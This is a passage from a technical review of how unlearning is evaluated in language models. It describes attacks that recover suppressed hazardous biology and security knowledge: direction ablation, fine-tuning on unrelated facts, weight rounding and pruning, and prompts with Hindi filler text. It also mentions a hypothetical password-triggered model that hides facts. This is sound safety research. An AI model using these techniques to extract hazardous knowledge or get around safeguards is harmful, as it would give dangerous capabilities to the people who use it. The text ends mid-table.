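Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, object that some evaluations put substantial new information into a model, so apparent recovery may be new learning. This objection is hard to make against direction ablation but easy to make against fine-tuning, particularly with 1,000 examples of general biology. The 2026 replication fine-tuned on school arithmetic problems instead. The RMU model's biology accuracy rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, while its MMLU accuracy fell by three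 points. Arithmetic can't have taught it the biology. Another checkpoint's biology accuracy rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its MMLU accuracy also rose, from chance level to 54.7%. Fine-tuning had repaired a broken model, so the gain in biology is weak evidence that biology in particular had been hidden.

The replication also found that multiple-choice scores can overstate recovery, because they compare only the probabilities of four letters, not the text the model would write. The NPO model reached 56.4% after direction ablation, yet its text was incoherent whatever the prompt. For the RMU model, the researcher read a small sample of explanations for answers that had changed. Only 40% supported the correct option, and 37% contradicted the model's choice or made no sense. In the remaining 23%, the letter was right but the explanation did not support it. The edit did not cause all of these problems.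 On questions that the RMU model got right both before and after the edit, 37% of the explanations were also contradictory, compared with about 7% for the original Llama.

Incoherent text is little use to someone who wants help from the model, but an auditor wants to know what the weights contain, and 56% on four-option questions is still far above chance. Some of the increase may not reflect hazardous knowledge, because a model that can make sense of the question again can also eliminate implausible options. A coherent model that had never seen the material might therefore score well above 25%, and neither Łucki and colleagues nor the replication tested one. This concern matters less for the Zephyr-7B checkpoint, whose accuracy returned to its original level.

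### Whether unlearning changes storage or retrieval

Activation patching is another way to find out what unlearning has changed. A researcher copies activations from one model into another at a chosen point, then lets the second model finish the computation. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) combined patching with restoring some of the original weights. They unlearned ten well-known concepts in each of two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and OLMo-7B, using DPO and Gradient Difference rather than RMU. Gradient Difference raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set.

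Their analysis treats each MLP as a memory. Every neuron has a value vector v, stored in the weights, which it can add to the residual stream. It also has a coefficient m, computed from the input, which sets how much of the vector it adds:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_n v_n

Unlearning could change the stored value vectors or the coefficients that retrieve them. Hong and colleagues restored the originals of each separately, five layers at a time. They measured how far the model's next-token scores moved back toward the original model's, with 1 meaning complete restoration. Restoring the value vectors gave less than 0.001. Restoring the coefficients of just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients together with attention outputs gave a peak above 0.9. Hong and colleagues concluded that unlearning had left the stored knowledge in place and changed how the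 model retrieves it.

Neither result is conclusive. Restoring the value vectors has no effect if the relevant coefficients stay near zero, even if unlearning had erased those vectors. The high scores are ambiguous because the copied activations come from a model that knows the facts and may carry the answers. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *TULIP* with facts about fictitious authors. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all the authors and another on only some. The second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens about the authors it had never seen, presumably because much of the wording is predictable. When they replaced its activations at one layer and position with the first model's, it predicted 100%. The second model's weights could not have supplied the missing facts, so they must have come from the copied activations.

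Direction ablation avoids this problem because it copies nothing about individual questions. A similar intervention works on methods other than RMU. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B facts about fictitious authors, then trained them with DPO to prefer "I don't know" answers. This training mainly changed the later layers, whereas RMU edits early ones. Shifting the activations along a single direction recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, and worked across several languages.

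In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) copy activations in the opposite direction, from the unlearned model into the original, and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer falls. The original model might supply the fact itself, so they compare this drop with the drop caused by copying from a model trained without the facts. If copying from that model lowers the log-probability by 2.0 at some layer, and copying from the unlearned model lowers it by 0.5, the layer counts as 25% erased. They leave out layers where even the model trained without the facts causes almost no drop.

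Averaging over the remaining layers, with more weight on those with larger drops, gives a score between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues tested this score on 30 models trained with the facts and 30 trained without them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it rated 0.971 at separating the two groups, compared with 0.927 for a version of the logit lens. In case studies, it also detected knowledge that purely observational measures had missed because unlearning had shifted the activations. But computing the score requires a model that never learned the facts. Such a model is easy to train when the facts are about invented authors, but for the hazardous biology in Zephyr-7B it would mean repeating the original training without that material.

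## Testing the weights by retraining on other facts and by rounding

Fine-tuning doesn't require a reference model that never learned the facts, and ten examples were enough to bring back most of the knowledge RMU had hidden. But what looks like recovery may be the model learning the facts again during fine-tuning.

Feng and colleagues demonstrated the problem with TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a small model that came out before TOFU existed and so could not have known anything about the authors. Yet after training on 100 to 500 of the questions, Phi-1.5 did significantly better on the others. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess, either across authors or among the ten questions on each author. An auditor who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could mistake it for hidden knowledge.

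They raise a similar objection to optimized prompts, such as the one that brought the RMU model to 53.9%. That prompt's 100 tokens, each chosen from about 32,000, can carry about 1,500 bits, and specifying the right option for 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. The prompt therefore had room for the answers, but Łucki and colleagues had fitted it to fewer than ten questions, so it had little opportunity to encode the answers to the others.

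### A definition of removal and a test for it

Deeb and Roger designed their test so that the training data cannot give away the answers. They start from a definition of removal that refers only to the weights. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949 instead, and the training texts had said so. If unlearning removes this fact, the weights it leaves behind should not differ predictably between the two cases. They can still vary, because training involves chance, but the variation should reveal nothing about the year. Let θ be the weights after the original training, U the unlearning process and Y the correct answer. The condition is

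I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is Shannon's mutual information. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, and someone who inspects the weights can name the right one 90% of the time, the weights hold at least 0.53 bits about the answer, out of a possible 1. Unlike usable information, this quantity does not depend on a family of decoders. The definition suits only questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge.

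Calculating this quantity would require training a language model many times with different answers, so Deeb and Roger use an attack to look for the information instead. They choose independent facts, meaning that knowing all but one wouldn't help someone guess the last. They split the facts at random into a training part, T, and a validation part, V, and make the model unlearn both. Then they fine-tune the unlearned model on T and test it on V, a method they call retraining on T, or RTT.

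One of the facts is that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and the model has to choose between 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. Suppose this fact is in V, and T includes the release of Pac-Man in 1980. The unlearned model picks 1978 for the king. Retraining then teaches it Pac-Man's release date and hundreds of other dates, none of which indicate when Juan Carlos became king. If the model now picks 1975, either the year was still in the weights or the model guessed correctly.

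One question cannot separate those explanations, so the test uses accuracy over the whole of V:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT) / (accuracy on V of the original model after RTT)

The original model gets the same retraining, so practice with the question format benefits both. Suppose V has 157 questions, and after retraining the original model answers 110 correctly and the unlearned model 97. The recovery rate is 97/110, or 88%. Guessing would give about 39 correct answers, so even a model that had lost every fact would have a recovery rate of about 36%. Subtracting those 39 from both scores leaves the unlearned model with 82% of the original's score.

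### What retraining brought back

Deeb and Roger used four datasets. Three cover knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. The first contains dates of 20th-century events, and the second contains MMLU questions in subject groups that share little information. The third contains the 785 WMDP questions on biology and computer security that remained after they removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. The fourth pairs invented names with random birth years, and they first had to teach the model these pairs by fine-tuning. T had 628 facts and V had 157.

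They mainly used Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods: RMU, Gradient Difference and Random Incorrect Answer, which trains a model on sentences that state the wrong options as facts. They unlearned from plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by suppressing a single format. They counted only runs in which accuracy on retained knowledge fell by at most 5% of its original value.

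Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% for knowledge from pretraining. Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, retraining restored much of the accuracy on historical dates, so the need to protect other knowledge does not explain the high recovery rates. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU-treated Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published.

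The birthdays gave a different result. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%, not far above chance. An earlier version of the dataset had accidentally given some people two birthdays, and with that version retraining had recovered the facts. In a correction to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), Roger wrote that unlearning seemed to have actually removed the birthdays, and warned that experiments on facts taught by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easier to undo. This result comes from one dataset, so it does not show that all fine-tuned knowledge is easy to remove.

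The birthdays also provide the control needed to answer Feng and colleagues' objection. When Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and retrained it on T, its highest accuracy on V was 31.2%. Some of the six points above chance probably come from reporting the best of several results, so T teaches little or nothing about V. The three pretraining datasets have no such control because the model had already learned the facts, so the argument there depends on which facts were chosen.

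Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found a possible leak in the security questions. Retraining raised accuracy on 21 of the 28 questions they analyzed. The correct option was the longest in 11 of those 21, but in only one of the other seven. Retraining on T might teach a model to prefer long options. The numbers are too small to settle this, and a preference for long options cannot explain the high recovery on historical dates, where every option is a year.

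Other experiments with separate training and test facts support the same conclusion. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) started with models whose accuracy on the forget set was 0% and fine-tuned them on a tenth of that set. In the worst case, accuracy on the remaining facts rose above 60%. The remaining facts may not have been independent of the training facts, so this is weaker evidence than the 88%.

### Why retraining can succeed where a probe fails

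Deeb and Roger argue that linear probes cannot detect information that is present only in the weights. They point to RMU models, on which probes score poorly although jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) still work. Retraining avoids this limitation because it changes the weights until the model retrieves the facts again, so they can be read from its answers.

They also tested RTT on facts that were certainly still in the weights. They taught a model the birthdays while keeping the upper half of its layers frozen, until it answered 98% correctly, so the facts had to be in the lower half. They then froze the lower half and applied Gradient Difference to the upper half, which could hide the facts but not erase them. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to learn whose birthdays to hide. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and 82% on the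 retain set. RTT quickly brought accuracy on the forget set back up to 83%.

A failed recovery is harder to interpret. RTT relies on the facts in T and V being hidden in the same way. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might not recover V. Roger describes a more troubling possibility, a model that recalls hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password. If such a model also resisted fine-tuning, retraining would not recover the facts even though they were still there. None of the methods Deeb and Roger tried resisted fine-tuning this well. One was designed to, but it failed once they tried a wider range of training settings. Still, the low recovery of the birthdays is consistent with removal but does not prove it.

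Recovered accuracy also depends on the question format. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often regained their accuracy when they chose between option letters, but not when they were scored by the probabilities of the full answer texts. The difference was largest for NPO. Deeb and Roger's multiple-choice results may therefore show only that a model recognizes the answers, though their definition concerns just what the weights contain.

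The method also requires many fine-tuning runs, and a skill such as programming is hard to divide into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others. Counting the steps a model needs to relearn would not require independent facts, but Deeb and Roger point out that this measure has no reliable baseline.

### How disruption affects recovery

Sondej and Yang suggest why so much knowledge comes back. They did 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack on separate facts. In each run, they marked when the model's loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. The attack could restore only the accuracy lost after that point. For example, if accuracy fell from 60% to 50% before that point and then to 30%, the attack would bring it back to 50% at most.

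They attribute this to representations that many facts share. Training a model not to give Paris as the capital of France can make it forget that fact, but it can also weaken its general representation of what a capital is. By their measure, such training suppresses Madrid as the capital of Spain 84% as strongly as it suppresses Paris. An attacker's training data uses the same general concepts, so fine-tuning on that data repairs them and makes the hidden facts accessible again.

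Sondej and Yang argue that this explains Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates, because a limit of 5% is far above 0.1%. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one is for accuracy and the other for loss. Sondej and Yang also found their threshold by trial and error, so it may not apply to other models.

The amount of disruption measured also depends on the text used. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity did not change on general text but rose about a hundredfold on harmless text about the same subjects as the unlearned material, so a check on general text alone would have missed the disruption.

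More disruption can make recovery harder. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly applied gradient ascent to the model Yi-6B, training it to predict the forget set badly. With a low learning rate, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 6.2% on retained text. Brief retraining restored both. With a learning rate six times as high, both fell to zero, and retraining raised them only to about 2%. That model had lost almost everything, so its failure to recover is not evidence that unlearning had removed the forget set in particular.

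Sondej and Yang developed Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) to avoid damaging shared concepts. Before each update, CIR removes from the activations and gradients used to compute it the components most common across the training texts. They combined CIR with a loss, called MLP Breaking in later work, that pushes each MLP's output away from its original direction.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* measured how much retraining reverses the changes that unlearning makes to a model's activations. It divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. If unlearning moves the activations along one direction from 4 to 10 and retraining moves them back to 4.5, retraining has reversed 5.5/6, or 92%, of the change. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, those with the largest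 variance. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the changes in the minor components.

A simplified theoretical model in the same study predicts this pattern. After n retraining steps, the recovery in direction k is approximately

1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · n)

where σ_k² is the variance in that direction and c is a constant. If c · σ_k² · n equals 3 for a dominant component, 95% of the change has been reversed. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is only 0.03 and the recovery 3%.

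The researchers therefore designed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss. The table shows percent accuracy on V after unlearning and again after retraining on T. The original model scored 64.0 on biology, 57.6 on security and 68.4 on historical dates.

| Method | Biology | Security | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
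| RMU with CIR | 27.9 → 47.6 | 28.0 → 50.5 | 30.7 → 37.4 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 43.3 | 31.7 → 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

With the last method, very little of the knowledge comes back, and the model's MMLU score falls by only about one point. The choice of components seems to matter, because security accuracy after retraining was 37.6% when the same number of random directions was removed, compared with 31.6% for MCU. Small differences in these results call for caution, because by the split that Sondej and Yang describe, their V would have had only about 22 biology questions and 33 security questions.

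Low accuracy after retraining also does not prove that the knowledge is gone. By the formula above, a component with a hundredth of the variance still recovers, but it needs a hundred times as many steps. The study also argues that the training signal in the minor components averages out, so an attacker could not reliably restore them. Even if fine-tuning cannot reliably restore them, a different method might still extract the knowledge.

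### Rounding the weights

Rounding can test the weights without any training data, so it cannot teach a model the answers. Many people run language models with rounded weights to save memory, a technique called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that it can undo unlearning. With N bits per weight, the rounded value of a weight w is

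Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With 4 bits, the step Δ is 200/8 = 25, so every weight becomes a multiple of 25. If unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is 200/128, or about 1.56. The two weights then round to 29.7 and 32.8, which preserves the change.

A small change to a weight can survive 4-bit rounding if it crosses a rounding boundary. For example, a weight that goes from 36 to 39 rounds to 25 before unlearning and 50 after. With boundaries 25 apart and weights spread evenly between them, a change of 3 crosses a boundary for 3/25, or 12%, of weights. The other 88% round to the same values as in the original model. Unlearning usually changes weights very little, because researchers use low learning rates to protect the model's other abilities.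 Zhang and colleagues list rates of 0.00001 or less in common benchmarks, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on the Harry Potter novels and then used gradient ascent to unlearn them, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages matched the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

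| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model scored 13% as high as the original. When both were rounded to 4 bits, it scored 89% as high. The model fine-tuned without the novels did not improve when rounded, so rounding alone does not produce the text. Across the unlearning methods that protect other knowledge, the average rose from 21% to 83%. Two more advanced rounding techniques, which use general text to reduce errors, gave similar results on news articles.

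These models had learned the novels and articles by fine-tuning, as Deeb and Roger's model had learned the birthdays. So the low recovery of the birthdays does not mean that unlearning generally removes fine-tuned knowledge.

Another researcher repeated the test with TOFU's invented authors and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and added pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer. This probability was 0.992 for the original model and 0.104 for one trained without the forgotten authors. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

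| Method | Unlearned | 8 bits | 4 bits | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

Neither rounding nor pruning could have supplied facts about invented people, so those facts must still have been in the weights. For Gradient Difference, pruning probably works because the weights that unlearning changed most were often among the smallest. In one type of MLP matrix, 76% of these most-changed weights were in the smallest tenth. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the figure for RMU was only 23%, yet pruning a fifth of RMU's weights restored almost as much. SimNPO had changed the weights two to four times as much as the other methods, which fits its better resistance to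 rounding.

The ranking of methods on the Harry Potter novels is the opposite of the ranking on TOFU. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding raised SimNPO's score on the novels from 0 to 71.3, while RMU's fell from 11.1 to 8.4. The unlearning settings, which affect how far the weights move, may matter more than the method. How a developer applies rounding also matters. *DurableUn* (2026) simulated 4-bit rounding of adapters, small sets of extra weights that hold the results of fine-tuning, and found that models behave differently once the developer merges the adapter into the main weights.

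Developers can make unlearning resist rounding by changing fewer weights by larger amounts. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. In the Harry Potter experiment, this lowered the 4-bit model's score on the forget set from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the score on retained knowledge from 51.3 to 35.5. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates the changes in selected layers, and a larger share of them survives 4-bit rounding. These results show that the changes are too large to round away, but large changes can also hide knowledge without removing it.

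## ELM, where unrelated text in the prompt restored both the answers and the probe reading

Rounding, retraining and deleting directions all require access to the weights. With ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), an unlearning method from 2024, changing only the prompt restored most of the model's lost accuracy and also raised the accuracy of probes that had previously detected almost nothing.

### Training a model to predict like a novice

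RMU sets a target for the activations of one layer and ignores what the model then writes. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, set a target for the output instead. It comes from the original model, which predicts different words depending on who is supposed to be writing. They put one of two prefixes before a hazardous text, attributing it either to an expert on the subject or to a novice. The treated model should then predict the next token x with probability

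P_target(x) ∝ P(x) · (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

All the probabilities on the right come from the original model and also depend on the preceding text. The number η sets the strength of the effect.

Suppose the text begins "Scientists call a virus's protein shell the", and only "capsid" and "cover" can follow. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 without a prefix, 0.8 and 0.2 with the expert prefix, and 0.4 and 0.6 with the novice prefix. With η = 1, "capsid" gets 0.6 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.3 and "cover" gets 0.4 × 0.6/0.2 = 1.2. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Gandikota and colleagues used η = 500, which would leave "capsid" with practically no probability.

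ELM trains the model toward this target on 5,000 biology passages of at most 700 characters. A second loss preserves its predictions on other text. For smaller models, a third loss trains it to keep writing fluently, often by changing the subject.

ELM training changes only layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, by adding adapters to them. In each adapted layer, a weight matrix W becomes W + BA. The matrix A reduces the layer's input to four numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. The size of this change depends on the input, and if the four numbers are zero, W + BA gives the same output as W did before unlearning.

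On Zephyr-7B, ELM lowered biology accuracy from 64.4% to 29.7% and MMLU accuracy only from 58.5% to 56.6%. Gandikota and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' probe experiment and found low accuracy at every layer. An automated search for nonsense tokens failed after 5,000 steps, and fine-tuning on the forget set raised biology accuracy only to 42.2%. ELM's activations had unusual lengths in the early layers but returned to normal in the middle ones, whereas RMU's stayed abnormal throughout. Gandikota and colleagues took this to suggest that ELM had removed the concept and left the later layers working normally. They also warned that their metrics might miss retained knowledge and that they had tested only in English.

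### The same weights with Hindi text in front

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They asked the WMDP biology questions in their original form and in more than a dozen altered forms, such as translations, poems and versions with irrelevant text in front. They recorded each model's written answer and which of the letters A to D had the highest score. For Zephyr-7B, they also trained linear probes on the residual stream at different layers.

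The ELM version of Zephyr-7B answered about 30% of the plain questions correctly. With Hindi placeholder text in front of the questions, it answered 57.3% correctly, compared with 66.5% for the original model. The filler recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy, and probe accuracy rose too.

Other ELM models show the same effect under a separate scoring method, which takes the highest-scoring letter as the model's answer. By this method, Zephyr-7B scored 55.1% with the Hindi filler. The table gives percent accuracy.

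| ELM model | Plain question | English filler | Latin filler | Hindi filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 30.2 | 35.2 | 37.8 | 55.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.5 | 40.8 | 34.3 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.0 | 39.6 | 35.8 | 53.7 |

It is unclear why Hindi works so much better. Translating the question itself into Hindi left Zephyr-7B at about 28%, so the language alone does not explain it. Jang and colleagues suggest looking at how the model splits the text into tokens. The number of tokens may also matter, because tokenizers designed mainly for English usually split Hindi into many more tokens than English text of similar length.

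*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found a related weakness by putting solved questions before the test question. One ELM model scored 26.6% on biology without solved questions, 39.7% after ones on the same subject, 47.1% after ones on a neighboring subject, and 55.8% after ones from MMLU. A second ELM model rose only from 33.2% to 39.1% with the MMLU questions, and scores for the other unlearning methods barely changed. Jang and colleagues had also tried five solved questions, but theirs came from WMDP biology and recovered little.

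In both studies, unrelated text helped more than text on the forbidden subject. This may be because ELM's adapters respond to passages about hazardous biology and respond less when most of the context is about something else. Neither study measured the adapters' response, so this is a guess.

### What the first probe had measured

The Hindi result shows why a null probe result doesn't establish that knowledge is gone from a model's weights. The first probe read the model's activations on the question alone. The second read the activations of the same model, with the same weights, when the Hindi passage came before the question.

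Adding text to a prompt does not change the weights θ, so they were identical in both runs. The passage h was the same for every question and contained no biology, so it could not indicate which option was right. The additional information about the answers must therefore have come from θ, which already held it in the first run, when the probe detected almost nothing.

The first result correctly described the activations that plain questions produce, but it was wrong as a description of the model. In the notation of usable information, I_V(f(θ, x) → Y) was close to zero while I_V(f(θ, h + x) → Y) was not. A better probe might have found more in the first set of activations, but changing the prompt made the answers readable with the same simple kind of probe.

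The probe readings also rose and fell with the accuracy of the model's answers, unlike in the Harry Potter model, where probes detected knowledge that the written answers did not show. In the ELM model, both measurements seem to have depended on whether the model retrieved the fact while processing the prompt.

### Two null results with one cause

In the same study, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored about 30% on plain questions and 30.7% with the Hindi filler. Its best score with any altered prompt was 33.4%. Jang and colleagues also found no meaningful information with the probes, and inferred that RMU had robustly removed the knowledge.

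They were testing the same published checkpoint in which direction ablation had fully restored biology accuracy. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) had also brought its accuracy back to 65.7% by fine-tuning on general web text. The prompts and the probes had both wrongly indicated that the knowledge was gone.

Agreement between two tests is strong evidence only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that knowledge is hidden or removed, and each test misses hidden knowledge 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, both tests miss it 4% of the time, and the probability that the knowledge is hidden after two null results is 0.04/1.04, or about 4%. If a single disturbance causes both misses, both tests miss it 20% of the time, and the probability is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. That is the same probability as after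 one null result, so the second test provides no additional evidence.

RMU is probably close to this second case. Every altered prompt still contained a question about hazardous biology, so RMU's random vector could still block the lookup that both the answer and the probe depend on. More prompts of this kind would not be independent tests.

The 30% average also combined two groups of questions with different accuracy. The RMU model gave a valid letter on only 37% of the plain questions (about 470), but 39% of those answers were correct, which is seven standard errors above chance. On the remaining questions, its highest-scoring letter was correct 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The model may have answered the questions whose wrong options were easiest to rule out, or the disturbance may have been smaller on those questions. Either way, the result is a reason to doubt that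 all the knowledge was gone.

Four other methods also resisted the altered prompts but lowered accuracy on general questions. Jang and colleagues note that this resistance may partly reflect a general loss of ability.

### Scores that depend on the answer format

Doshi and Stickland had tested RMU and LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, mainly by changing prompts. They put five solved questions from other subjects first, rephrased questions or translated them. The largest increase they reported was 1,750%, but their accuracy score counts every reply without a valid answer as wrong:

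accuracy = share of questions answered × accuracy on answered questions

Dividing their overall accuracy by their accuracy on answered questions gives the share answered. The table shows three of their comparisons, in percent.

| Model and subject | Prompt | Accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with LLMU, security | Plain | 1.0 | 2 | 51.4 |
| | Farsi translation | 17.8 | 38 | 46.8 |
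| Zephyr with RMU, biology | Plain | 14.6 | 37 | 39.1 |
| | Hindi translation | 29.3 | 91 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 with LLMU, biology | Plain | 3.0 | 5 | 59.4 |
| | Hindi translation | 37.4 | 77 | 48.6 |

The 1,750% increase in the first comparison came entirely from answering more questions, since accuracy on the answered ones fell slightly. The RMU model's score doubled for the same reason, but it ended up close to the 30% the model already got on plain questions when its highest-scoring letter was counted as its answer, so this is little evidence of recovery. The last comparison is more convincing, because the model answered most of the questions and got nearly half of those right.

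Solved questions from other subjects had a similar effect on Llama 3 with RMU. Five elementary mathematics questions with their solutions raised its biology accuracy from 10.8% to 21.3%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 29.6% to 30.4%.

Jang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by scoring invalid replies at 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and by also scoring the most likely letter. ELM's recovery does not depend on the format, since the model already gave a valid letter for about 90% of plain questions.

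### Asking for the same fact indirectly

Rewording a question usually leaves its subject and answer unchanged, but other tests change how the model has to reach the answer. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 12 methods to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget famous people. A direct question might be "Who wrote *The Shining*?", and an indirect one "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" To answer the indirect question, the model has to identify the book and then its author, Stephen King.

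The unlearned models correctly answered on average 20.1% of one-step questions, 27.0% of two-step questions and 33.9% of three-step questions. The original model scored lower on questions with more steps, at 98.6%, 97.2% and 84.1%. The unlearned models kept about 20%, 28% and 40% of the original accuracy.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, found a less regular pattern with six methods on three larger or similar-sized models. They measured the share of the original accuracy that each method removed. Chains of facts were harder to suppress than direct questions in only 10 of 18 combinations of method and model, and results varied a great deal with the type of reasoning. One method, which subtracts the weight changes produced by fine-tuning on the forget set, removed 63.5% of Llama's accuracy on chains but only 27.6% on questions that reason backward from a false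 consequence.

The difference between direct and indirect questions was clearer when Qian and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge by sampling repeatedly, repeating key words in the prompt, or rounding the weights. Recovery was higher for indirect questions in 40 of 54 comparisons and equal in two. For Llama treated with RMU, rounding recovered 59.2% on direct questions and 76.3% on indirect ones. These rates depend partly on the judgment of the language models that wrote the indirect questions and checked their quality.

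The script of a question can affect whether a model passes a test of forgetting. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) made Llama 3 forget fictional authors in English. The model then passed a test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian, and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed when the same Hindi questions were written in Hindi's native script. The test compares the model with one that never learned the forgotten facts, so a failure could also reflect a difference between the two other than remaining knowledge.

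Shah and colleagues offer an explanation for the results on indirect questions. They translated the original model's activations into words and found that, for direct questions, the person appears mostly in the middle layers. For two-step questions, the intermediate item, such as the book, appears in layers 1 to 11 and the person in layers 12 to 32. Unlearning on direct questions may disrupt the processing of those questions but leave much of the processing of two-step questions intact. If so, a probe trained on direct questions would read the activations that unlearning had disrupted most. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues trained probes on indirect questions, so it is unknown whether such probes would reveal the answers more clearly.

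## Decoders that write out the answer where multiple-choice probes fail

The probe in the original RMU experiment predicted the letter of the correct option. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (September 2026), Reisizadeh and colleagues instead trained decoders that write out an answer in words from the activations of a single layer, without any options. These decoders recovered material that unlearned models no longer gave in their answers, including a good deal from a model treated with RMU.

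### A separate output layer for each layer

A language model's last step is its output layer, a matrix with one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. It gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For each layer ℓ, Reisizadeh and colleagues copied this matrix, attached the copy W_ℓ to that layer's activations, and trained only the copy. The training objective is

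minimize over W_ℓ: average of −Σ_t log P(a_t | R_ℓ(q, a_1 … a_{t−1}); W_ℓ)

Here q is a question, a_t is the t-th token of the correct answer, and R_ℓ is the activations at layer ℓ after the model has processed the question and the earlier answer tokens. If an answer has two tokens and the decoder gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. After training, the decoder picks a first token, the model processes it, and the decoder picks the next token from the new activations.

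These scores are still linear in the activations, so the decoder is no better than a letter probe at undoing a complicated encoding. Its advantages are that it learns from every token of every answer and starts with weights that already translate activations into words. It is also far larger. For Zephyr-7B, with 4,096 activations and about 32,000 tokens, it has roughly 131 million weights, compared with 16,388 for the four-way probe.

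The decoders were trained on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested on the other 20%. The experiments used TOFU, WMDP and the news half of *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from BBC articles and the Harry Potter books.

| Benchmark | Material to forget | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
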